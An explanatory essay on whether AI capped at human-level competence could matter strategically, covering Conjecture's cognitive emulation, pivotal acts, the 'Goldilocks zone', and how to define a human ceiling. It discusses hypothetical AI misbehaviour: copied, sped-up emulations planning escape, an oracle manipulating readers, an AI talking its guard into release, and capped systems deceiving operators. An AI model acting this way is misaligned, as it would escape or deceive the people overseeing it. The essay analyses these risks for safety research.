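# Whether AI capped at human-level competence can be useful enough to matter strategically

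## Human-bounded AI and the dilemma it faces

Human-bounded AI is artificial intelligence designed to be no better than humans at any task. Its ceiling is the level of human competence it may not exceed. Most leading developers build unbounded systems, which have no designed ceiling. They train neural networks with as much data and computing power as they can afford and want the result to be as capable as possible.

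The reason for capping AI at human-level competence is safety. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has no settled method for systems far more capable than their overseers, who could not check such a system's plans and might not notice if it misled them. People have more experience managing other humans. Employers, courts, auditors and banks all rely on a rough knowledge of what one person can do in a day and how clever a fraud is likely to be. On this view, an AI system that stayed within those limits ought to be manageable by the same means. The safety bound is the claim that a system is safe because its abilities stay in the range people know how to handle.

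Strategic relevance is the ability to change how the transition to advanced AI turns out, which is a higher standard than usefulness. A capped system that handles correspondence as well as a good clerk is useful, and may make its owner rich, without affecting what happens when somebody else builds an unbounded system.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the AI safety company Conjecture in March 2022, according to Conjecture's *Our Story*. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a community that released some of the largest open-source language models of its time, so they had first-hand experience with the methods they came to distrust.

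In *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023), Conjecture announced its new main line of research, cognitive emulation (CoEm), which proposed building AI from understandable parts that reproduce human reasoning and stay in the human range. The goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work. People could leave a fully aligned AGI to act alone because its goals would be good. A bounded system might have no goals worth trusting, but a careful user could still work with it because its builders would know beforehand what it could and could not do. Conjecture thought bounded systems would be far simpler to achieve and a useful step towards full alignment.

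Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human thought, whatever software carries them out, so that a system would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess." The word "emulation" can mislead here, because the economist Robin Hanson uses "em" for a simulation of a physical human brain. A CoEm system was supposed to be open to inspection, whereas a simulated brain is as opaque as the original, so anyone who trusts it has to trust the copying process.

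Conjecture objected to current methods' reliance on "Magic", its term for computation that works although nobody knows how. Most modern machine learning counts as Magic, as does much of human intuition. Developers usually gain new abilities by adding more Magic, through larger networks and longer training, and find out afterwards what they have made. Users were still discovering things that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do long after its release. Conjecture proposed to use as little Magic as possible and to record where it remained, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers write "unsafe" to mark code that escapes its safety checks. If the opaque parts were few and labelled, builders could predict the abilities of the whole system and stop before it exceeded the human range.

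Under the heading "Exploit the Human Regime", Conjecture explained why that range is worth staying in. Laws and regulations are designed for actors with human limits, so they fail to contain an AGI of unknown ability. CoEm systems were meant to have those limits, so that they could replace the people in any safety scheme without much changing how the scheme behaved. Conjecture granted in a footnote that humans are not inherently aligned, and that nobody should expect a human mind to hold up through 100,000 years of improving itself. This is a large concession for any plan that involves running human-like minds very fast. The advantage of staying in the human range is only that people know roughly where human thinking works and how badly it fails elsewhere.

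Conjecture described its plan for using such systems in a few lines. Once people had powerful bounded systems that accepted correction, they would use them to work on the hard problems of the "acute risk period", when somebody could build an uncontrollable AGI and nobody would know how to make one safe. The systems would vastly speed up progress in epistemology and in formal alignment methods that would hold even for superintelligence, and Conjecture hoped to end the period before anyone deployed the first AGI. This claim of strategic relevance depends mostly on the speedup being vast, since a system that made alignment research a few per cent faster would help any laboratory but would not end the period.

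*An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (Conjecture, July 2023) added some engineering detail. The company would build libraries of "macros", each doing one human-level task with the help of small models trained for the purpose, rather than rely on the most intelligent model available. For each new task, a supervising system with a person in the loop would assemble a new module in steps that the user could read and edit. The design excluded autonomous agents and swarms of agents. Conjecture said the result would intentionally be less powerful than superintelligence. It expected the remaining danger to come from people misusing the systems rather than from the systems' own aims.

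Conjecture had also admitted in its February post that this approach was slower. It compared the approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took engineers a great deal of handwork and is far weaker than the simpler AlphaZero, which taught itself. Some readers replied that the work would come too late to matter. Outsiders could judge little of this because Conjecture withheld most technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build the most general AI they could.

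By December 2024 Conjecture was publishing a roadmap for "Cognitive Software". According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was closing and became US Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. Conjecture's history page still describes cognitive emulation as the company's roadmap, but the newest article there dates from December 2024. The acute risk period has not ended, and Leahy now wants governments to impose the limit. Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy* includes a discussion of banning superintelligence outright.

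### Three ways to impose a ceiling

On the podcast Clearer Thinking (2023), Leahy discussed how feasible it is to build an AI system exactly as intelligent as a human. Conjecture's method was for engineers to assemble the system from parts they understand and leave out any part that would take it past the human range.

Developers can instead use imitation, training a model to predict what a person would do or write in a given situation. The model's competence should level off near that of the people it copies.

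A limit can also come from outside the design. Developers can test a system and withhold it if it scores above the human level, or a government can set the limit in law. Aguirre (2023) called for hard national and international limits on the computation used to train and run neural networks, verified by security measures in the hardware. Computation is easier to measure than competence, but the same amount produces more capable systems as training methods improve.

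### What a ceiling leaves open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three forms that a greater-than-human intellect could take.

- **Speed superintelligence** can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Imagine a bookkeeper who closes a firm's annual accounts in the time it takes to make coffee. An ordinary bookkeeper could have made every entry.
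- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects, organized so that together they far outperform any one of them. An aircraft manufacturer gives the idea, since its staff produce an airliner that no single engineer could design. Bostrom kept the term for groups that would far surpass today's organizations too.
- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, whatever its speed. A dog cannot learn to read a train timetable, and neither more dogs nor more time would help. A quality superintelligence would stand to people roughly as people stand to the dog.

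Capping an AI's competence at human level rules out quality superintelligence by definition, but it doesn't limit how fast the system runs or how many copies run at once. Engineers could therefore keep every copy within the cap and still end up operating a speed or collective superintelligence.

### The dilemma

A commenter on Conjecture's February post asked how the company planned to use its system once it had one. People can hire someone instead of running one human-level mind at human speed, the commenter wrote, but a thousand of them running at 1,000 times normal speed are a completely different AI system. The commenter expected optimization pressures inside that larger system to lead to a "sharp left turn", alignment researchers' term for a sudden jump in capability after which a system that had behaved well no longer does. Someone would then have to align the whole system, and the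 commenter had not heard Conjecture propose a way to do that.

A person-year equivalent is the work one person does in a year. One copy of a human-level AI running at human speed would supply about one a year, while a thousand copies running at 1,000 times that speed would supply a million if nothing delayed them.

Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Operators run a human-bounded AI either on the scale of labor they could hire, with a few copies at about human speed, or far above that scale, with many copies, high speed or both.
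2. On the scale of labor they could hire, the system adds little that hiring people would not.
3. Labor that people can already hire is not enough to change how the transition to advanced AI turns out.
4. Far above that scale, the copies together form a system whose abilities lie outside the range people know how to handle.
5. The safety bound gives no assurance about a system outside that range.
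6. Therefore a human-bounded AI lacks strategic relevance if operators run it on a small scale, and lacks the safety bound if they run it on a large one.

Critics of human-bounded AI accept all five premises. A defender has to reject at least one, and each choice leads to a different defense.

The commenter supported premise 3 by arguing that if a single human-level intelligence at ordinary speed could solve alignment, or any equally hard problem, then a person could solve it too. This argument is persuasive for one copy of an average mind but weaker for a hundred copies of the best researcher in a field, because nobody can hire a hundred of that person. The example of the hundred copies counts mostly against premise 2, which treats a copy as a substitute for a recruit and overlooks how scarce some recruits are.

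Conjecture's texts suggest another reply to premise 2. The user of a CoEm system could read and correct its reasoning steps, whereas an employee's reasoning is mostly hidden. A second reader added that such systems would not unionize and that people could switch them off. These advantages improve the quality of the help but not its quantity. They matter strategically only if the shortage is of workers whom people can trust and check. The February plan involves a vast acceleration of research, so it appears to need quantity as well.

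The sides disagree most over premise 4. Another commenter pictured the emulations, copied and sped up, as a smarter-than-average civilization with thousands of years to plan its escape. A defender can reply that a ministry or a car company also contains many thousands of minds and is still subject to the law. But one commenter on Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* took the race between AI companies as evidence that people do not know how to make corporations behave safely. That would leave the safety bound in doubt even if no copy ran faster than a human.

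Conjecture planned to avoid the problem by never running the swarm. In its July introduction, the company kept a person in the loop, working at human speed. Having that person approve every step would lose most of a thousandfold speed-up, while having them approve only finished results would leave most of the work unwatched. A useful middle course may exist, but the company gave no figures for how much output a person could properly supervise.

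Premise 5 follows from the definition of the safety bound, so a defender cannot just deny it, but can look for another reason to think the system is safe. Composition offers one, because a part that engineers understand at normal speed is still the same part at 1,000 times that speed. But understanding single parts may not be enough to understand what thousands of them do in combination, and no one has shown that it is. The argument from composition is also unavailable for a system that is safe only because it imitates people.

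Premise 1 may be the weakest of the five because scale is continuous. Between one extra employee and a million, operators could run fifty copies at five times human speed, or a thousand at ordinary speed under human managers. Let R be the amount of labor at which a capped system becomes strategically relevant, and S the amount at which the safety bound fails. The dilemma holds only if R is at least as large as S. If R is smaller, operators can choose an amount between the two at which the system both matters and stays manageable. Treating each as a single number is a simplification, since fifty years of work from one fast copy and one year of work from fifty slow ones may carry different risks. Neither the commenter nor Conjecture estimated R or S.

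R also depends on what other developers are allowed to build. Another reader thought the proposal would translate easily into a law that no AI may do anything you could not pay an employee to do. R is high for a company that adopts this rule alone, because its systems have to affect the outcome while rivals build without limits. If governments enforced the rule on every developer, capped systems would not have to compete with unbounded ones, and much less labor might be enough.

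## What a capped system must do to matter

R, the amount of labor at which a capped system becomes strategically relevant, depends on what the labor has to achieve. Preventing every developer in the world from losing control of an unbounded system is a very large job, and adding ordinary labor may not be enough, however much is added.

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, that means settling the transition to advanced AI in humanity's favor, or drastically raising the chance that it goes well. This strict standard excludes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann hypothesis, because each would leave the alignment problem just as unsolved as before.

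The strict standard rules out arguments that connect a small effect to a large outcome through a long chain of possible steps. Arbital gives the example of a researcher who seeks an AI safety grant for a paper on driverless trucks. The researcher argues that unemployed truckers slow the economy, that a slow economy makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Every step is possible, but the paper is one small influence on international relations among thousands. By the same reasoning, a capped system would count as relevant even if all it did was save an alignment researcher an hour of paperwork.

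The entry also compares AI development to dealing from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, and red ones are good while black ones are disastrous. A card that slows the dealing by 1% makes no important difference, but a card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Strategic relevance is somewhat broader than being pivotal, since twenty separate one-point gains would together also change how the transition turns out.

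### The provability oracle

It is easy to make a safe system if it doesn't have to do anything strategically important. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The "relevant limited AI" problem is to describe a system constrained enough to be much safer than an unrestricted one, but still able to do something that prevents catastrophe. The people who posed the problem consider it open, and human-bounded AI is one candidate solution.

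Their standard illustration is a dialogue between two invented characters. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group, keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice puts the machine in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. Alice limits the answers to a few bits and proposes to ask only which of two policies is better for the world. But if the machine's goals are bad, even that choice could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

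In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the machine writes a proof of it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A simple checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. The proof is then destroyed, so no one reads anything the machine wrote. Bob agrees that this design might be safe but objects that it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and says the oracle could advance mathematics by two centuries. Bob answers that it would advance alignment research by perhaps a week or a month, because most of the work is thinking up the right theorems and very little is proving them. Alice then proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems too. This would help, but it would reopen a rich channel through which the oracle could influence how people design the next AI.

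A provability oracle does nothing to stop other people from building other kinds of AI. Humanity cannot solve this by deciding to build only provability oracles, because it has no way to choose one kind of AI and keep to that choice indefinitely. The same objection applies to one company's promise to build only human-bounded AI.

The example is less damaging to human-bounded AI in another respect. The oracle may be superhuman at mathematics, and it is safe because it can send out very little information. A human-bounded system would be safer because its competence is limited, so it could communicate normally. It could propose theorems, explain them and answer objections, which is the part of the work Bob wanted help with. It could also mislead its users, but only about as skilfully as a person could.

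### What computer-checked proofs add

Part of Alice's proposal has since come true. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used its AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the result as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with no human-readable paper. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reported that Alpöge's outline of the argument made no sense to experts, one of whom took it seriously only because of the Lean code. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lean had already become important to work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one mathematician held back a result until it could be checked.

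Nobody ran these projects to test the oracle, so any conclusions about it are inferences. The proof supports the safety half of Alice's design, because people accepted a result they could not follow once a checker they could trust had verified it. The proof is not evidence about containment, because Alpöge worked for months with Claude, a general-purpose model with many ways to affect the world.

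Bob's complaint about usefulness also looks sound so far. The Riemann hypothesis has now been proved, but nobody has shown that the proof brings us closer to solving alignment. Torres recounts that one of the four questions the Lean community's checks had to answer was whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Mathematicians had agreed for generations on what they wanted to prove about the Riemann hypothesis, but no one has an agreed formal statement of what it means for an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, so even a perfect prover would have no statement to prove. If the lack of such a statement is the main obstacle, a system with only human-level ability that could help find the right definitions might be more useful for alignment than a superhuman prover.

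### Four tests of relevance

People who discuss limited AI have different achievements in mind when they ask whether it could matter.

| Test | What would pass | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive act | Preventing every developer from building a dangerous system | Shutting down one company's project |
| Research speed-up | Safety and defensive methods ready before anyone needs them | Faster work on safety and on dangerous systems alike |
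| Economic output | Explosive growth, at about 30% a year or more | One very profitable firm |
| Buying time | A delay long enough to finish work that would have come too late | A delay that nobody uses |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that no weak system could pass the first test. Preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power over the world. If people could do it themselves, they could do it today without AI. So the AI has to do something people cannot work out for themselves, and a system able to do that is too capable for weakness to make it safe. The essay gives destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation.

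In terms of the dilemma, Yudkowsky holds that R is at least as large as S, the amount of labor at which the safety bound fails. But his argument passes quickly over the difference between tasks people cannot work out how to do and tasks they lack the labor to do in time. Checking and rewriting the software that runs every power grid is a task of the second kind, because programmers understand each part of the job but there are too few of them. Human-bounded AI could supply that labor without superhuman insight. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that secure power grids do not stop a rival from building an unbounded system, and this seems right for the first test.

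Arbital treats human minds as sufficient for a pivotal act if they run fast enough. In its example, an AI that cannot model people in any detail builds a device that scans fifty researchers' brains and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do a century of thinking in less than four days. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they would have almost unlimited time to check their work before much changed in the outside world. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposed something similar with thousands of copies of the best thinkers. These examples show that a ceiling on competence does not by itself rule out strategic importance, even by the strictest test. However, the safety bound is most doubtful at this scale, and a powerful AI would first have to build the scanner.

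Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody had found a weak pivotal act but questioned whether a single institution has to perform such an act. Many institutions could bring about a pivotal outcome together without any of them planning to do it alone. Critch thought this would create safer relations between AI companies and militaries, but admitted it required solving a great many coordination problems.

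*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Paul Christiano, 2022) went further and called the notion of a pivotal act misguided. Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that aligned systems can lower the risk by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and by using up "free energy", the untaken easy gains that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. If ordinary systems have already secured vulnerable computers and filled the profitable gaps in the market, a rogue system has less to exploit. Christiano also pointed out that a company able to destroy the world's chips could dictate anything else it liked, and that governments would treat it as a threat to their existence.

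A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* made the related complaint that the term artificially separates actions that differ only by degree and encourages people to look for heroic ones. Complex systems mostly do not become safer through heroic actions. Arbital's worry about endless small excuses is still reasonable, so anyone who relies on many contributions should explain how they add up.

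Suppose, for illustration, that safety methods need 20 years of work at today's pace, and somebody will build a dangerous system in ten. Capped AI would have to make safety research at least twice as fast. If rivals use AI to build the dangerous system in five years, the necessary speed-up rises to fourfold. If evidence of danger leads governments and companies to wait two years, so that the system arrives after 12 years instead of ten, the necessary speed-up falls to about 1.7-fold. Christiano has in mind cases like this, where neither the delay nor a 1.7-fold speed-up would be enough alone, but the two together would be.

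Estimates of how much AI could speed up research vary widely, but the second test depends on the gap between the speeds of alignment research and AI research as much as on either speed. Christiano expected that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it would also be able to greatly accelerate alignment research, but he conceded that this would not eliminate the problem. In *AI for AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place. Carlsmith urges people to use AI labor for safety during this period, but thinks it is unclear whether they will benefit from it, especially for long.

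In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a written conversation from December 2022, Christiano expected concern about AI to produce a delay of roughly three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical bad scenario. Capped systems could help by running experiments that make the danger plain. In the same conversation, Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour said that AI systems would eventually have to propose complex and potentially dangerous plans to get humanity through the acute risk period. His claim, made two months before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation, is close to Yudkowsky's point. Christiano asked why an AI could learn to make such plans while a supervising AI with the same training data could not learn to judge them.

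Of the four, economic output is the weakest sign of strategic relevance. Economic models differ on whether human-level labor could produce growth of 30% a year, which would double world output in under three years. Even if it could, a richer world could spend as easily on unbounded systems as on defenses. Output matters strategically if it changes what developers want to build, for instance if they see that they can earn most of the expected profits without removing the cap.

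### The Goldilocks zone

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post that Mateusz wrote at the research organization Convergence Analysis, builds a proposal on that hope. It treats an AI system as a point in a space with one dimension for each capability. The "Goldilocks zone" of this space contains systems capable enough to deliver a large share of the benefits people expect from superintelligence, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe that nobody could interrupt. The post's central conjecture is that systems in this zone can safely provide the key benefits.

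The systems in this zone would have uneven abilities. One of the post's examples, a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs, needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuasion or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Human-bounded AI, by contrast, is limited to human level but may have every human skill, including fraud and hacking. A system could therefore stay within the limit on every skill and still fall outside the zone.

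The two proposals also disagree about alignment research. Mateusz requires builders to know a domain well enough to predict and limit what the system can do in it, and therefore rules out automating alignment research, except for subtasks that people can reliably oversee or verify. Conjecture intended its systems for that field. If Mateusz is right, a system in the Goldilocks zone may pass the economic test but contribute little to alignment research.

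To show that the zone isn't empty, somebody has to build a system that falls within it. Mateusz offers AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a proof of concept. AlphaFold is very useful to biologists and will not cause a catastrophe on its own, so it shows that narrow systems can be both safe and valuable. But few people doubted that, and AlphaFold falls far short of most of the benefits of superintelligence.

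Showing that the zone is empty is harder, because the claim covers every possible design. The most direct evidence would be an ability that all the large benefits require and that is itself enough for catastrophe. Planning long projects in unfamiliar conditions is a plausible candidate. Repeated failures to remove dangerous abilities from a model without damaging the useful ones would also be evidence, although they might only reflect the limits of current training methods. The post cited the uneven abilities of early 2025 models as a reason for optimism. One model, for example, could answer doctoral-level science questions but not play perfect noughts and crosses. The Riemann proof is some evidence the other way, since it came from a general-purpose model rather than a specialized prover.

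The answer also depends on how people measure the boundaries. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* objected that capability is not a single quantity and that a system's safety depends on much besides its capability. Better monitoring could raise the upper threshold and open a zone that was previously empty. Mateusz adds that a model can gain abilities when built into a larger system, so tests of the model alone may misjudge its position relative to the boundaries.

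Even if AI near the human level can be useful enough to matter, developers may find it hard to stop there. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* thought the main difficulty was stopping at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. Christiano, too, expected no strong technological obstacle near the human level. Developers who want to stop there would have to impose a limit themselves, and they would need to know which humans they are measuring against.

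## Which humans set the ceiling

A developer who promises to stop at human level still has to choose which humans, because the term is used for at least five different ceilings. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objected to the phrase "human-level AI" because it leaves open which humans and which capabilities it means. The phrase also doesn't account for the abilities in which AI is already superhuman.

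| Ceiling | What a system at that ceiling could do | Whether any human has had that profile |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | Follow written instructions, plan a journey, compare two phone contracts | Roughly, although everyone is well above or below the median at something |
| Median professional | Prepare ordinary accounts, draft a simple will, treat common illnesses | Millions of people in one occupation each, nobody in all of them |
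| Best living expert, one field per system | The hardest individual work in that field, with ordinary ability elsewhere | Yes, the expert |
| Best at everything | The hardest individual work in every field, and problems that cross many fields | Nobody |
| Organization | Design and certify an airliner, run a hospital | No individual, but many organizations |

A laboratory could build a hundred systems that each match the best living expert in a different field, or one system that matches all hundred experts. Every skill would be at human level in both cases, but no human has ever had the single system's combination of skills.

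### Percentiles of which population

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to put numbers on these levels. It compares AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" system matches an unskilled person or is somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system, renamed "Exceptional" in a September 2025 revision, the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall because it was Competent only at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding.

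A percentile means little without its reference group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a later DeepMind proposal, would test ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That group is sensible for testing memory but would be strange for testing surgery. Fewer than one adult in a hundred is a surgeon, so an adult at the 99th percentile of surgical skill has never operated, while a surgeon at the 50th percentile of the profession can take out an appendix. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses another standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

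The DeepMind levels also set only minimum performance. A Competent general system must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and may be superhuman at some. A company could therefore stop at the Competent level and still have a system that finds software flaws better than any human. Human-bounded AI needs a maximum on every task, which none of these scales provides.

### How far the best are from the median

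Which workers set the ceiling matters little if the best are only slightly better than typical ones. Estimates of this gap vary widely, mostly because researchers measure output in different ways.

*Individual Differences in Output Variability as a Function of Job Complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) pooled studies of how much employees produced. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs and about 48% in the most complex jobs. If output in those complex jobs follows a bell curve, a worker at the 99th percentile produces about 2.1 times the average.

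Scientific publishing looks far less equal. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Alfred Lotka (1926) counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n². Under that rule, about 61% of authors publish a single paper, while the most productive 1% each publish at least about 60. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) found similarly long tails among more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (Beck, Beatty and Sackett, 2014) replied that the long tails partly reflect the choice of measures, such as counts of awards and publications.

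So the 99th percentile is about twice as productive as a typical worker in studies of employees and 60 times as productive by paper counts. Paper counts probably exaggerate differences in ability, because a famous scientist also has assistants, equipment and a long career. An AI with the same mind but no laboratory would lose part of the lead. Studies of employees probably understate the differences, because employers reject weak applicants and many jobs limit how much even an excellent worker can do.

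*On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) proposes an explanation for the long tail in scientific productivity. It lists eight factors, such as finding a good problem, recognizing a result, knowing when to stop, and writing it up, and supposes that a scientist's output is proportional to their product. Somebody with a modest 50% advantage in each factor would then produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. An AI system could match the best person on each factor, and might then be far more productive than any of those people.

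### One mind with every expert's skills

A person with uniformly excellent faculties may well exist. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties they list. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, roughly one person in 100,000 would match that system, compared with one in 10²⁰ if the scores were independent.

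Professional skills are harder to combine in one person, because each takes years to learn. A surgeon may train for more than a decade, and a person has time for at most three or four such careers. Nobody has been the best living surgeon, contract lawyer and number theorist at once.

A system that knew every field as well as its best expert could do more than those experts do separately, because some discoveries require combining knowledge from different fields. In *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson compared two sets of medical papers that rarely cited each other. One linked fish oil to thinner blood, among other effects. The other linked unusually thick blood to Raynaud's syndrome, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea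 some support. Someone without rare talent could have seen the connection by reading both literatures. The system could look for thousands of such connections.

This makes the combined expert a good answer to the claim that a capped system adds little beyond what hiring people would. But it also weakens the safety bound. Someone who wants to commit a large crime usually needs help from a chemist, a forger or a person inside the target, and any of them may refuse, blunder or go to the police. Much ordinary security depends on this. A system with every expert's skills would need fewer accomplices, so people's experience of managing one another might be a poor guide to managing even a single copy running at human speed.

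Whether this system is human-bounded depends on how tasks are defined. If the tasks are heart surgery, contract drafting and number theory, it stays within the cap on each. If one task is to single-handedly solve a problem that needs all three, no human can do it and the system exceeds the cap. Anyone who writes a cap into a contract or law will have to list the tasks, and a list of separate skills gives a much looser cap than a list of whole projects.

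A team of people could solve the same problem, so a ceiling also has to specify whether organizations count. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI's five-level scale of AI progress included AI that does the "work of an organization", a level missing from DeepMind's scale. DeepMind compares systems with individual humans, so it would class an AI that could do all the work of an aircraft manufacturer as superhuman. A ceiling set at the level of organizations would permit that AI. It would also permit an AI that could build unbounded AI, since organizations are doing that now, so it is hard to see what safety this ceiling would provide.

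### Tools and notation raise the ceiling

Multiplying two large numbers was once specialist work in Europe. Ten-year-olds now learn it at school, using Hindu-Arabic numerals and a written method. The level of human competence has risen, even though these children's brains are no better than those of medieval merchants.

AI can also raise the human ceiling. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AI programs surpassed the best humans. A Go program capped at the best human level of 2015 would now be weaker than the best human players, because they have learned from uncapped programs.

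Test designers must decide which tools the human comparison group may use. Morris and colleagues, for example, would compare a self-driving car with a human driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the likely alternative to the car. Burnell and colleagues would give human participants the same tools as the AI, but warn that some tools change what a test measures. For example, a memory test becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers.

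Both recommendations make sense for judging usefulness, but they are risky in a safety limit. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. If human ability includes whatever a person can do with the newest AI, that proof falls under the ceiling, and the ceiling rises with every new model. A fixed limit needs a date and a list of tools, such as what people could do in 2020 with a search engine and ordinary software. But a system held to that limit becomes less useful by comparison every year, as people and their tools improve.

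### Gifted liars are human too

If the best humans set the ceiling, a capped AI could be as good at persuasion and deception as the most skilled people. It could have the talent of Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud for many years while American regulators examined his firm several times without uncovering it. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

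Eliezer Yudkowsky tested a closer case in 2002, playing an AI that tries to talk its guard into releasing it. Two volunteers who had been confident that no AI could persuade them each let him out after a text conversation. In three later games for higher stakes, he won once and lost twice. He did not publish the conversations, and five games with volunteers are weak evidence about trained guards in a real laboratory. But the games suggest that some people can sometimes talk their way out of confinement.

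The DeepMind levels support the same conclusion. Morris and colleagues expect many concerns about extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them. The Exceptional level begins at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, so a system could raise these concerns without exceeding the best humans at any task.

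One remedy is to set different ceilings for different skills. A system might be as good as the best chemist but no more persuasive than the median adult. This idea borrows from the Goldilocks zone, which excludes skilled persuasion from a drug-discovery assistant altogether. But honest work also uses persuasive skill. A scientist who can explain why a popular theory is wrong, anticipate objections and answer them has most of the skills a manipulator needs.

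### A ceiling that works in chess

Developers can set a ceiling for at least one skill, chess, and measure whether it holds. Players have ratings based on their results, and the website Lichess has published records of an enormous number of games between players of every strength.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) used these games to train Maia, a set of nine neural networks. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one rating band, with the bands running from about 1100 to about 1900. It was trained to predict the move a person would make rather than the best move. The networks predicted human moves correctly about half the time, more often than weakened versions of ordinary chess engines did, and each was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on. This matters for a safety claim that depends on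 familiarity, because a strong engine that makes random blunders may have the same rating as a club player without choosing moves or making mistakes the way one does.

Later systems made the ceiling adjustable. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Allie learned from human games and adds a variable amount of search. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Zhang and colleagues found that, against players rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of only 49 rating points.

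However, a model trained to imitate people can still outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model on games by players rated no higher than 1000. When they made it choose its most probable move nearly every time, it played at about 1500. This works because different players make different mistakes. For example, if 40% of weak players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six mistakes, a model that copies these frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. The same method gave no such gain when the training games included players rated up to 1500, perhaps because their play was less varied.

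Developers who cap a system by imitation therefore have to test what it does rather than rely on who produced the training data. They can do this in chess, where ratings are easy to measure and predict how often a capped player will lose to an uncapped one. Few professions have anything similar; nobody keeps a rating of every lawyer and a record of every decision each lawyer made. A chess rating also covers only one narrow skill, whereas a general system would need thousands of separate ceilings.

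### Present systems are above and below the ceiling at once

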